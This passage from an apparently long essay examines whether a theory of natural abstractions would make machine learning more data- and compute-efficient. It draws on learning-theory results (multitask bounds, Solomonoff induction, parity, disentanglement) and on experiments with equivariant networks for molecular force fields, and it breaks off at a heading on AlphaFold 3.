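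The theorem behind these numbers requires at least 20 earlier tasks (twice the number of features), with well over 1,000 examples of each. Together, the earlier tasks must depend on all 10 features, and their inputs must vary in every direction that the new task's inputs do. A theory that supplied the features would make most of these conditions unnecessary, which could matter in a field with few related tasks, such as the study of a rare disease.

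Du and colleagues also proved a similar result for a small neural network whose number of features isn't fixed in advance. Penalizing large weights, a common part of training, is enough to make the network share what it learns between tasks. This is some evidence that developers can benefit from shared concepts without being able to name them.

A theory of natural abstractions might supply a list of concepts or only their general form. Baxter points out that assuming some small set of features exists is much weaker than knowing which features they are, and the learner in this model needs only the weaker assumption. Engineers already make that assumption when they train one network on many tasks, so a theory of the general form would save data only if it narrowed the range of possible features further.

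In the example, that would reduce the 1,000 × 10 in the estimate of how many examples are needed to learn the features. If the theory ruled out enough candidates to cut this from 10,000 to 1,000, the learner would need 100,000 examples of other tasks instead of a million. It would still need about as many examples of each new task as before. The theorems on natural latents don't establish how large the reduction would be, so for the kind of theory that Wentworth expects, premise 3 is plausible but unquantified.

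### Labels and raw experience

A theory could reduce how many labeled examples a learner needs (examples that someone has marked with the right answer) or how much raw experience it needs to form its concepts. The apple puzzle is only about labeled examples.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, analysed a learner that gets both kinds of data. It first fits a latent variable model to u unlabelled examples, then uses n labelled ones to learn how the latent variable relates to the answer. Its error, compared with the best possible predictor, is at most about

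√(A/u) + √(B/n)

where A measures the complexity of the latent variable models it considers and B the complexity of the final prediction rules. A learner with only the labelled examples has an error of about √((A + B)/n), if we assume that the two complexities simply add.

Suppose A is 10,000, B is 10 and the target error is 0.2. Learning from labels alone takes about 250,000 of them. A learner with a million unlabelled examples needs 1,000 labels, and one with 100 million needs 277. A learner that started with the right latent variable model would need 250.

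So when unlabelled data is plentiful, knowing the right concepts hardly reduces the number of labels needed. In this example it saves only 27 labels, but it also makes 100 million unlabelled examples unnecessary. The saving in unlabelled examples is the one that would matter to developers of language models, who train mainly on huge amounts of unlabelled text.

These figures compare upper bounds, so a better method might still do well with labels alone. *Provable benefits of representation learning* (2017) rules this out in one simple model, where a few hidden genres explain each user's ratings and the task is to predict a label that depends on those genres. A learner that first uses unlabelled ratings to learn how to work out the genres then needs very few labels, while any method that uses only labelled examples needs substantially more.

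Unlabelled data doesn't always help. Ge and colleagues give an example in which each input is a list of independent random numbers and the latent variable is a weighted combination of them. The distribution of the inputs doesn't depend on the weights, so a learner can't infer anything about the weights from unlabelled inputs, however many it sees.

To exclude such cases, they assume that the unlabelled data is informative, meaning that a model that closely matches the input distribution must also be nearly right about how the inputs relate to the latent variable. The model may still differ from the true one in ways that don't affect the final prediction, such as how the clusters are numbered.

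Natural latents appear to meet a condition of this kind. Because natural latents over the same parts of a system are equivalent, the distribution of those parts determines the latent, apart from its labels. In the example with independent random numbers, the parts share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant. The theory would help no more in that case than the unlabelled data.

The concepts that the theory picks out are the ones a learner could in principle get from enough unlabelled data. Knowing the theory might help it learn them from less data, but wouldn't give it concepts it couldn't otherwise learn. This is a problem for the argument that the theory would greatly improve sample efficiency.

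### The least data a concept could take

Wentworth suggests a lower limit on the raw experience a learner needs in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). If a concept has entropy S, a learner needs at least S bits of information about it to learn it. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a concept that could be any of 1,000 equally likely candidates has an entropy of about 10 bits. Wentworth offers this limit as an example of the sort of claim he would like to make precise, not as a theorem.

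By the definitions of information theory, data that completely settles which concept is the right one must contain all the information the learner was missing. The entropy of a concept like "tree" is hard to determine because it depends on which alternatives the learner considers and how likely it thinks they are.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A learner with no other source of information needs about 10 labels to identify one of 1,000 equally likely concepts, while the finite-class bound uses 99 to guarantee 90% accuracy. This limit is compatible with a child learning a word from one example, because naming an object can convey much more than one bit, as it does in the clustering model.

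A theory of abstraction could reduce the data a learner needs by ruling out alternatives in advance, but only by a limited amount. This fits Wentworth's view that physical concepts may still require data and prior knowledge about our particular world. The theory might imply that a rigid object's position and orientation are worth tracking, but it could hardly imply that people keep water in bottles with lids, because a world could have the same physics and no bottles.

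The remaining facts may not take many bits to describe. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe what water bottles look like and how people use them. An image of a million black-or-white pixels can hold up to a hundred times as much, although most of what it holds has nothing to do with bottles. The lower limit therefore doesn't rule out learners that need much less data than today's, but it doesn't show whether a theory of natural abstractions would help anyone build one.

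### Learning to act

The results so far are about prediction, where the learner's choices don't affect which examples it sees. Good concepts can also help in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, but they are not always enough.

The easiest way for natural abstractions to help is through state abstraction, which means treating situations as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, a robot looking for a charger might be in any of 10,000 positions in a building with 20 lights, each on or off. Position and lights together have about 10.5 billion combinations, so trying four directions of movement in each takes about 42 billion trials. If the robot ignores the lights, it needs 40,000 trials.

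This works if the lights don't affect the rewards or where the robot ends up when it moves. If one of them showed whether the charger was on, a robot that ignored it would treat situations that call for different actions the same way.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that has a good set of features in a world with no smaller version like the robot's. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, they proved that the number of attempts the learner needs may still grow exponentially with the length of the task.

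The proof uses a maze shaped like a branching tree. At each step the learner goes left or right, and exactly one of the final positions has a reward. If the tree has 30 levels, there are 2^29 final positions, or about 537 million. Even with a complete map of the tree, the learner can do little except try them one at a time, because the map doesn't show where the reward is.

Surprisingly, this maze has a good representation. Du and colleagues give each position a list of numbers, chosen so that the lists for different positions are almost unrelated. The list for the rewarded position can then serve as a set of weights. Multiplying these weights, number by number, by any position's list and adding the results gives about 1 for the rewarded position and about 0 for every other. This simple formula predicts every position's value quite accurately, but the learner can't work out which weights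 to use until it has found the reward.

The number of attempts needed grows at least in proportion to the smallest of the number of positions, 2^H and exp(de²/16), where H is the number of levels, d is the number of features and e is the largest prediction error. With 30 levels and an error of 0.1, about 33,000 features are enough to require on the order of a billion attempts. The proof works with random lists of numbers, so nearly any choice of features allows a hard case.

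The lower bound doesn't apply if the features are good enough. Earlier work by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy shows that when the world contains no randomness and the features predict the value of the best course of action exactly, the number of attempts grows only polynomially, or no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The bound also doesn't apply when the error is small relative to the number of features and levels. A representation that is accurate by ordinary standards can therefore still have too large an error to avoid the bound.

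What the features predict also matters. Du and colleagues proved a separate exponential lower bound for features that identify the best action perfectly, with a clear margin between right and wrong actions, but don't predict how valuable each situation is. With these features, the number of attempts needed grows at least in proportion to the smaller of 2^H and 2^d. Knowing the value of each situation helps the learner more than being able to express the right choice in simple terms.

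The problem becomes much easier if the learner can watch an expert. If its features can express the best actions, the learner needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations to copy those actions well. Language models first learn from human-written text, which contains many examples of people solving problems. For such systems, the lower bound is more of a concern on tasks that nobody has demonstrated than on tasks that people already know how to do.

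The maze is also unusual in giving no hint of where the reward is. Wentworth described a very different case on AXRP: when someone drops a sugar cube into a dish of water, *E. coli* find it by tracking whether the sugar concentration rises as they swim. Information about the sugar has spread through the water, so a bacterium doesn't need to search the whole dish. The redundancy condition for a natural latent is a test for this kind of spread-out information, and in worlds that contain it, a theory of abstraction might help a learner notice it. The maze has no such information about the reward, so even a learner with perfect concepts would still have to search.

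## Whether knowing what to look for makes it cheaper to find

Premise 4 is that a learner built on the theory can find the natural abstractions with a practical amount of computation. Needing less data doesn't guarantee this, because the calculation can still be enormous. The clearest example is a theory of learning that needs very little data but that no computer can carry out.

### Solomonoff induction

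In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict any sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer program could generate. The predictor starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As the data come in, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match. It predicts the next bit by taking an average of the remaining programs' predictions, weighted by the programs' weights.

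Suppose the shortest program that generates the sequence is K bits long. Its weight is 1/2^K, and the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. Whenever the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, so the total weight can't fall below 1/2^K, and the predictor can make this kind of mistake at most K times. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

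In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences that contain randomness:

Expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program the total is at most 347 over an endless sequence, so the errors must eventually become very small.

The predictor is impossible to compute, because computing it would require knowing which programs eventually produce the data, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will ever finish. Putting a time limit on each program makes the calculation possible but far too slow to be practical. There are 2^100 programs of 100 bits, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all.

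Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal learner and puts a bound on its errors, which is more than any theory of abstraction does yet. The theory has influenced practical methods that favour short explanations, but engineers can't build the learner it describes. A theory of natural abstractions could likewise satisfy premise 3 and fail premise 4.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a method that lowers their loss step by step. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, alignment researchers discuss whether gradient descent is a rough, computationally feasible approximation to Solomonoff's method. Another researcher, kh, thinks gradient descent is very far from optimal learning in Solomonoff's sense (*kh's shortform*). If so, there is plenty of room for better learners, but Solomonoff's theory doesn't show how to build one.

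### From integrals to equations

Wentworth ran into the same difficulty when he tried to compute abstractions directly. In the September 2021 update to *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he gives the example of a chair divided into small patches of wood. Suppose we want to know what 20 patches in one leg imply about 20 patches in the back, and each patch can be in 10 states. Each set of patches has 10^20 possible states, so a full table of probabilities has 10^40 entries, and each additional patch makes it ten times larger.

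Even one entry can take a lot of computation, because it requires adding up the effects of everything unobserved in between. In general this is as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

As Wentworth points out, human brains have no room for such tables, so there must be more compact ways to store abstractions. Language models also work without such tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 fragments, and a model can calculate a probability for any of them. The tables' exponential size rules out the most direct calculation, but learners can evidently use other methods.

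Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and he first hoped to extend it by treating more complicated systems as roughly linear within each small region. The plan failed because of chaos. In a chaotic system, a path leaves a small region, makes a long loop and comes back very close to where it started. What happens on the loop determines which information survives, and an approximation that covers only the small region leaves that out.

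The Telephone Theorem seemed to offer a way round the problem. An unchanging quantity must carry any information that survives in the long run, so researchers could skip the table and look for functions f and g such that f(X) = g(Y) for neighbouring parts X and Y. In a gas observed at two times, both functions would give the total energy. Wentworth expected solving such equations to be hard in general, but much easier than computing the probabilities.

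*The Telephone Theorem*, his 2021 post on the result, gives an example using string. Someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and then does the same with each new string. Suppose each cut has a typical error of 1 mm. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and each differs from the original by about 3.2 mm. Their average length differs by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change it.

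The average is easy to find once someone thinks to try it. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, and there are infinitely many to try. One commenter on the post had no idea how to find such quantities in general systems.

In September 2021 Wentworth thought he was very close to an "abstraction thermometer" that worked on simulations. He was relying on a general formula for the probabilities, but its proof failed, and so did his attempts on the Game of Life. The 2025 update to *The Plan* still lists efficiently working out a system's high-level laws from its low-level details as an open problem.

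The same update describes another approach, in which researchers train several neural networks on images or video and look for what their internal representations have in common. This could teach researchers a lot about natural abstractions. But the networks would still have to find those abstractions through ordinary training, so the approach wouldn't by itself make the search more efficient.

### Information that is present but unusable

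The mathematics of natural latents measures how much information one thing contains about another, but not how much work it takes to extract. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the difference with a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, yet someone who has only the scrambled version can't make use of it. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is a familiar example of the same kind. The product determines the primes, but recovering them can take far too long. (Nobody has proved that true one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography assumes that they do.)

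Testing for the natural latent conditions doesn't show whether a network has stored a latent in a usable form. Suppose a network scrambles a natural latent with a one-way permutation before storing it. The scrambled latent can still be calculated from either part of the system, and the parts are still independent given its value, so it gets the same redundancy and mediation scores as the original. Adding those scores to the loss would not push the network toward the usable version.

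The example is less worrying for concepts with few possible values. A temperature recorded to the nearest degree might have a few hundred, so anyone who knew the scrambling rule could try each in turn. Scrambling hides only latents with a vast number of possible values, such as a full description of a scene. A network is also unlikely to scramble its own concepts, since its later layers have to use them.

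Still, a theory meant to guide design would need a measure of how easily a learner can use a concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention work on a version of information theory for observers with limited computing power. They think the results on abstraction might mostly carry over, but that the theory might also need important changes.

### Parity

A concept can also be easy to use but very hard for a neural network to find. In the subset parity problem, a learner sees labeled strings of bits. The label is 1 if a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

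With three bits, the problem is easy to solve by hand. If the string 100 has the label 1, the first bit must be in the subset. If 110 also has the label 1, the second bit is not in the subset, because counting it would have made the total even. If 011 has the label 1 too, the third bit must be in the subset, so three examples are enough to identify one subset out of eight.

With 100 bits there are 2^100 subsets, but 110 random examples are enough to identify the right one more than 99.9% of the time. Each example gives an equation about which bits belong to the subset. *The subset parity learning problem* points out that an undergraduate with a semester of abstract algebra can solve these equations, and a computer needs about a million simple steps.

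Gradient descent does badly here because it needs partly correct guesses to predict better than wrong ones. A guess that is wrong about one bit predicts the labels no better than a coin toss, and the same is true of a guess that is wrong about fifty, so the learner can't tell when it is close. Networks can find small hidden subsets, since 100 bits contain only 161,700 subsets of three. But there are about 17 trillion subsets of ten, and ordinary gradient descent has practically no chance of finding large subsets.

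The parity problem is an excellent example of the effect premise 4 depends on. Someone who knows that the rule is a parity, but not which one, can find it with a quick calculation instead of a hopeless search. A theory that described the form of natural abstractions precisely enough might make them similarly easy to find.

The natural latent conditions are not that precise. For example, two 100-bit strings could each have a hidden subset of bits and be random except that the two subsets always have the same parity. This shared parity is an exact natural latent, because either string determines it and the strings are otherwise unrelated.

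A learner that knows the theory would look for a function of the first string that always equals a function of the second. There are 2^200 ways to choose a pair of subsets of bits, one from each string, and any wrong nonempty pair matches in only half of the samples, however close it is to the right one. If the learner also knows that both functions are parities, it can find them with about 210 samples and some algebra. Almost all of the reduction in computation comes from knowing that the functions are parities, which isn't part of the theory.

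Even then, the method is fragile, because it needs every label to be correct and most real data contain some noise. Suppose one label in ten is wrong in the original 100-bit problem. The chance that 110 labels are all correct is about 1 in 100,000, so the algebra will almost certainly fail. About twice as many examples would still identify the subset in principle, but finding it becomes so difficult that cryptographers have designed ciphers that rely on that difficulty.

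Everyday concepts are probably easier to find. Many small patches of an apple's skin show its colour, so a learner doesn't have to combine distant pixels in exactly the right way. If a concept can be read from any patch of 10 black-or-white pixels, the learner has only 1,024 patterns to consider, compared with 2^100 for a patch of 100 pixels. Redundancy across small parts therefore makes the search easier, but the examples in *Natural Latents* meet the conditions more closely when the parts are large. A practical method would need parts small enough to search but large enough to come close to meeting the conditions.

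### Separating the factors

A learner has to find the information that concepts contain and also separate the concepts from one another. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that separating them is impossible from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Their theorem is about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the independent factors behind data, such as the size and brightness of objects in pictures.

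Suppose size and brightness are independent and each follows the same bell curve, in suitable units. We can define two new quantities:

A = (size + brightness) / √2
B = (size − brightness) / √2

A and B are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows A and B can work out the size and brightness, so both pairs describe every picture equally well. A learner that sees only the pictures can't tell which pair people would call the real factors. Switching from size and brightness to A and B amounts to rotating the axes of a graph, and other angles work too, so there are infinitely many such pairs. Locatello and colleagues extended the argument to other smoothly varying independent factors by converting them to bell curves, rotating them and converting them back.

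More data or computing power wouldn't help, because all the candidates fit the data equally well. Statisticians have long known of related problems in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying traits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) connects the issue to machine learning by treating the common factor model as a very simple generative neural network.

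The theorem is consistent with the result on natural latents. The pair of size and brightness contains the same information as the pair of A and B, so the two pairs count as the same latent. But that result isn't enough for a designer who wants a network to learn "size" as a separate concept.

Wentworth and Lorell's idea of looking for components that are natural over different chunks could break the tie. Suppose two regions of each picture each reveal an object's size but not its brightness. A learner can then recover the size from either region, but not A or B, because both also depend on brightness. The learner still has to know which regions to compare, though, and even 20 regions have more than a million subsets.

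*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows how the right assumptions can help. It studies machines with hidden states that receive actions and produce outputs. One example is a two-state machine that alternates between 0 and 1 unless told to stay where it is. A four-state machine can behave identically, and merging its equivalent states gives back the two-state machine.

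Machines that produce the same behaviour need not all reduce to one simplest machine, and Cifuentes proves that this remains true when small errors are allowed. They do share a simplest form if we consider only machines whose next state is determined by the current state, the action and the output. The same is true of linear machines, which represent their states as lists of numbers and update them by linear rules. For both kinds, Cifuentes shows that, under certain conditions, machines that behave almost identically have almost the same simplest form.

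The simplest linear machine can be built from a table that lists the probability of every possible future after every possible history. The table is infinite, but if all its rows are linear combinations of a few basic ones, a finite part determines the rest. As with parity, assuming a particular structure reduces the problem to linear algebra. This is close to what Wentworth hoped to do for abstractions in general. But the result is about machines whose behaviour is already known, and it doesn't establish how much data or computation a neural network would need to learn one.

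### Learning in small pieces

Wentworth and Lorell suggested that singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, would probably be a necessary foundation for their work. A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* objected that the theory in its basic form describes a learner that compares all possible settings of a network, whereas gradient descent explores only a few neighbourhoods. The commenter argued that gradient descent can find complicated solutions only if it can learn them in small pieces.

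The commenter roughly estimates that if a solution has n parts and is useless until all of them are in place, finding it takes about e^(cn) steps, where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the solution in stages that each lower the loss, the largest stage takes most of the steps.

In the comment's example, a network learns a solution of size 120 by first learning two separate pieces of size 50, then a piece of size 30 that connects them. If c were 0.1, finding the whole solution at once would take about 163,000 steps, but learning it in stages would take about 317. The commenter had not worked out the mathematics properly or tested it, so the figures only illustrate the idea.

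If the estimate is roughly right, a description of the finished concept helps a designer less than a series of easier concepts that lead up to it. In the parity problem, a teacher could show the network the running parity after each bit, which would split the impossible task into 100 easy ones. But the teacher would already have to know the hidden subset.

A theory of abstraction might do better with everyday concepts, for example by showing that a learner should master surfaces before objects and objects before events. That would support premise 4. But existing networks already learn some useful stages without such guidance. Image networks usually learn to detect edges in their early layers and combine them into more complex shapes in later ones.

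### Computing natural latents

We have at least one general method for computing natural latents, which is based on resampling. Imagine ten fans of the same football team, each wearing a scarf in the team's colour and a hat in a random colour. We pick one fan and replace their outfit with one drawn at random from those that are likely given what the other nine are wearing. The scarf stays the same colour, but the hat probably changes. After we have done this many times for every fan, we can still tell the team from the scarves, but we can no longer tell anything about the original hats. The information that survives the resampling, in this case the team, is the redundant information.

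*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses this idea to turn a probability distribution into a natural latent and works through the calculation for a normal distribution. The method is mainly useful when researchers need to be sure that no better natural latent exists, for example when they design a toy world to test a learning system.

The method depends on how likely each outfit is given the others, so it needs a good model of the data before it starts. A researcher could use the method to extract abstractions from a trained network, but a learner without such a model couldn't use it to learn faster.

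Real data also have no sharp line between information that survives resampling and information that doesn't. If each fan has a 1% chance of wearing the wrong scarf, resampling will eventually change the team colour, but this could take an extremely long time. Statisticians who use the same kind of sampling normally want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, and Chan, Lang and Jenner note that redundant information slows this down.

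### Is the real world easier?

Parities and one-way permutations are extreme cases, and real-world concepts may be much easier to learn. Brains and neural networks routinely find useful concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and developed concepts that human players also use. This is good evidence that learners can feasibly find many natural abstractions.

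The success of AlphaZero and similar systems is weaker evidence that a theory would reduce the computation needed, because they didn't use one. A theory may save little computation on concepts that gradient descent already finds easily. Knowing a concept's general form may also not help if the concept is as hard to find as a noisy parity. The theory would be most valuable for concepts in between, which gradient descent finds slowly or not at all but which have some structure that a better algorithm could exploit. Ordinary parity, without noise, is one example, but nobody knows how common such concepts are in photographs, text or scientific data.

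AI systems may also be able to exploit this structure without a new training method. A participant in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* notes that a person given the parity problem could probably think to try linear algebra. A language model that can write and run programs could do the same, even though it would be hard to train a network directly on the parity labels with gradient descent.

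Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, wrote the review that criticised work on natural abstractions for neglecting learning theory. She argues that a claim about what all minds learn has to account for how they learn, including which abstractions they can acquire with feasible amounts of data and computing.

Kosoy also notes that two agents could reach the same beliefs about the world but store them in entirely different ways. She expects efficient learners to need a compact language for building complex ideas from simple ones. Wentworth's diagrams of which variables depend on which are a candidate, but she suspects the right language is somewhat different.

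Her criticism is more serious for premise 4, which is about how efficiently concepts can be learned, than for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which could still be true if minds converged on the same concepts by slow and wasteful routes. To support premise 4, researchers would need to describe a class of worlds rich enough to include things like apples, then prove that an algorithm can learn them in a reasonable time using the natural latent conditions and does worse without those conditions. The corresponding proof for parity takes a page of algebra, but the problem is still open for natural latents.

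## Experiments with structure built in by designers

Researchers have not yet built a learner around a theory of natural abstractions, but they have often built other true facts about the world into machine learning systems. The results are the closest evidence we have of what such a theory could do. Correct structure can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, at least when data is scarce. Researchers still dispute whether the advantage lasts as data and computing power grow, partly because large networks often learn the same structure on their own.

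### Symmetry

If we rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if its outputs always follow its inputs in this way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input and g is any transformation in a chosen group, such as the rotations. Rotating the molecule doesn't change its energy, a special case of equivariance called invariance. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that a rotated molecule is still the same molecule. The arithmetic of an equivariant network guarantees this, so its hypothesis class excludes every rule that breaks the symmetry.

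The finite-class bound gives a rough estimate of how much built-in structure reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose there are 1,000 possible images and a rule gives each one of two labels, so there are 2^1000 possible rules. Now suppose the images come in sets of four that differ only by quarter turns, and the right label never depends on orientation. A rule then needs only one label for each of the 250 sets, which leaves 2^250 possible rules. To get a rule that is right on 90% of new images, with 95% confidence, the learner needs 1,763 examples instead of 6,961, or about a quarter as many.

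*The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) proved a similar result for kernel regression, which makes predictions by comparing inputs. Knowing a finite symmetry helps as much as multiplying the amount of data by the number of transformations in the symmetry, so one with four transformations helps as much as having four times the data. Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, can also lower the dimension of the problem, so that errors fall faster as data is added. For example, suppose the inputs have nine dimensions and the target is smooth enough. If the symmetry removes three dimensions, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 times as much data instead of 32 times.

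*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) finds that the gain in sample efficiency from building in a symmetry reaches the size of the symmetry group only in the limit of large samples. For a learner that ignores the order of ten interchangeable objects, the theoretical gain in that limit is a factor of 3,628,800, the number of orders in which the objects can be listed.

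These theorems don't directly cover ordinary neural networks. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the prediction on small networks that had to classify points in a ring. The labels alternated around the ring in a pattern that repeated between 1 and 12 times, so the symmetry was known exactly. In theory, doubling the number of repeats should double the equivariant network's advantage. Adly's best estimate of the growth was a little higher, but the more cautious of two error ranges included no growth, and repeating the experiment with finer steps gave inconclusive results.

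In the clearest result, a network with the wrong symmetry did worse than one with no symmetry built in. The first network averaged its answers over as many rotated copies of each point as the correctly symmetric network, but rotated them by 0.7 times the correct angle. A slightly wrong theory of abstraction could therefore be worse than none if engineers enforced it strictly. Although premise 3 held in this case, Adly notes that the correct symmetry saved data but not compute, since the equivariant network has to process every rotated copy.

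### Forces on atoms

The best-known data savings come from simulations of molecules and materials, which require the force on every atom at every moment. Quantum-mechanical calculations provide accurate forces but are very slow, so researchers train networks to approximate them. Each training example requires one of these slow calculations, which makes data efficiency valuable.

*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, an equivariant network, and compared it with an earlier network, DeepMD. NequIP was trained on 133 arrangements of water and ice, and DeepMD on 133,500. NequIP's typical error on the forces in liquid water was 12.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, against 40.4 for DeepMD. NequIP also predicted the forces more accurately in all three kinds of ice tested.

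The thousandfold saving applies only to forces. The same version of NequIP was less accurate than DeepMD on energies, with an error of 1.7 against 1.0 for liquid water and 12.7 against 0.8 for one of the ices. When Batzner and colleagues gave energies more weight in training, those errors shrank, but NequIP was no longer more accurate than DeepMD on forces in liquid water. One reason for the difference is that each arrangement provides three force labels for every atom but only one energy label, so 133 arrangements provide far more than 133 force labels.

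NequIP and DeepMD differ in many ways besides symmetry. To isolate the cause, Batzner and colleagues compared versions of NequIP with each other. The simplest version describes an atom's surroundings using only quantities without direction, such as distances. Others also use vectors and more complicated geometric objects, which rotate with the molecule. With 1,000 training examples of aspirin, the simplest version had a force error of 41.9 units. Adding vectors cut this to 12.9, and the most complicated version reached 8.5.

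The equivariant versions also improved faster as data increased. This was surprising because a better method usually lowers the whole learning curve without making it steeper.

However, the simplest version also respects rotational symmetry, since distances don't change when a molecule turns. To get the large saving, the network needed not only the symmetry but also an informative way to represent directions that was consistent with it. This is a problem for the theory of natural latents, which identifies the information a concept contains but not how a network should store it.

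### More data and more computing

A correct assumption is most useful when data is scarce, so its value might disappear at the scale where leading developers work. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. It compared a standard transformer, the general-purpose design behind language models, with an equivariant transformer that was otherwise as similar as possible.

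One series of experiments varied the amount of training data while holding computation fixed. The equivariant network did much better than an ordinary one on small datasets. Data augmentation could close this gap, but only after thousands of passes through the data. It trains the ordinary network on randomly rotated and shifted copies of its examples, so that the network learns the symmetry from them.

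Augmentation is easy to program, but the designer still has to know the symmetry. Adding rotated copies, for example, requires knowing that rotating the scene rotates the answer. The result is therefore better evidence about where to use this knowledge than about how much it helps. A theory of abstraction might likewise help with preparing data, even if building it into a network's design brought no further advantage.

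In separate experiments, Brehmer and colleagues gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the computing from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's at every amount of computing. On their fitted curve, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as much computing to halve its error. But they counted operations rather than training time. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and ordinary transformers are easier to run efficiently on current hardware. The largest amount of computing they tested was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

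In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building in rotational symmetry grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules. The first has no built-in rotational symmetry, while the other three are exactly symmetric but describe geometry in different ways. Each network's error fell as a power of the amount of data or computing. The table gives the increase in data or computing needed to halve the error, calculated from the fitted powers.

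| Network | Increase in data | Increase in computing |
|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 9.4 times | 130 times |
| Arrows (EGNN) | 5.9 times | 55 times |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms (GemNet-OC) | 4 times | 15 times |
| More complicated geometric objects (eSEN) | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |

If these trends continue, an unconstrained network will fall further behind as compute budgets grow. The result also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of counting operations. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, the most constrained network's lead over an ordinary network kept growing, even though the ordinary network used data augmentation.

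Symmetry alone can't explain the table, because the last three networks all have it and still differ greatly from one another. The theorems about dimension also predict only a small effect from symmetry, since a molecule of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates and rotational symmetry removes just three of them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh think symmetry may help in some way that current theory doesn't capture. Another possibility is that the better networks are better at describing arrangements of several atoms, which would fit the NequIP results.

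The same study also tried to teach the symmetry through the loss, by adding a penalty for the network's errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This slightly improved how fast the network learned from data, but it didn't improve how performance scaled with computing, and training took about six times as much computation. The result is discouraging for the suggestion that engineers could add the natural latent conditions to the loss, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried only one kind of penalty.

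Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) suggests that networks with augmentation would eventually match equivariant ones, but only after extremely many passes through the data. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), a study of models for fluid simulations, finds that equivariance matters most for small networks with little data, as is usual in that field. Among networks given only a single point of the fluid at a time, the equivariant version did worse than the ordinary one at every dataset size, probably because a single point contained too little information for symmetry to help.

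### Networks that learn the physics themselves

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues took the opposite approach to the same kind of molecular data in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They trained a plain transformer on the raw coordinates of the atoms, without specifying which atoms could influence each other. Designers of molecular networks usually do specify this, typically by limiting influence to atoms within a fixed distance of each other.

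The network learned a distance rule without being given one. In its early layers, the influence of one atom on another fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electrical forces do, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, a range in which designers had been choosing cutoffs by hand. In later layers, the network extended its range for isolated atoms and shortened it for crowded ones, which a fixed cutoff can't do. The hand-built rule was therefore a good approximation, but it would have prevented the network from finding a better one.

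Kreiman and colleagues also trained a version with a billion parameters. With the same data and amount of computing, its accuracy on energies and forces was competitive with a network designed around physics. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, by contrast, found a steep penalty for leaving symmetry out, but that penalty may apply only to their unconstrained design rather than to all such designs. Their unconstrained network was not a transformer, because they had trouble training transformers stably on this task, and Kreiman and colleagues used a different training procedure with two stages.

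The transformer's success is evidence for premise 1 of the argument about natural abstractions and against premise 5. The transformer arrived at much the same structure as human physicists, as we would expect if that structure is natural, but it did so without anyone specifying that structure in advance.

### AlphaFold 3

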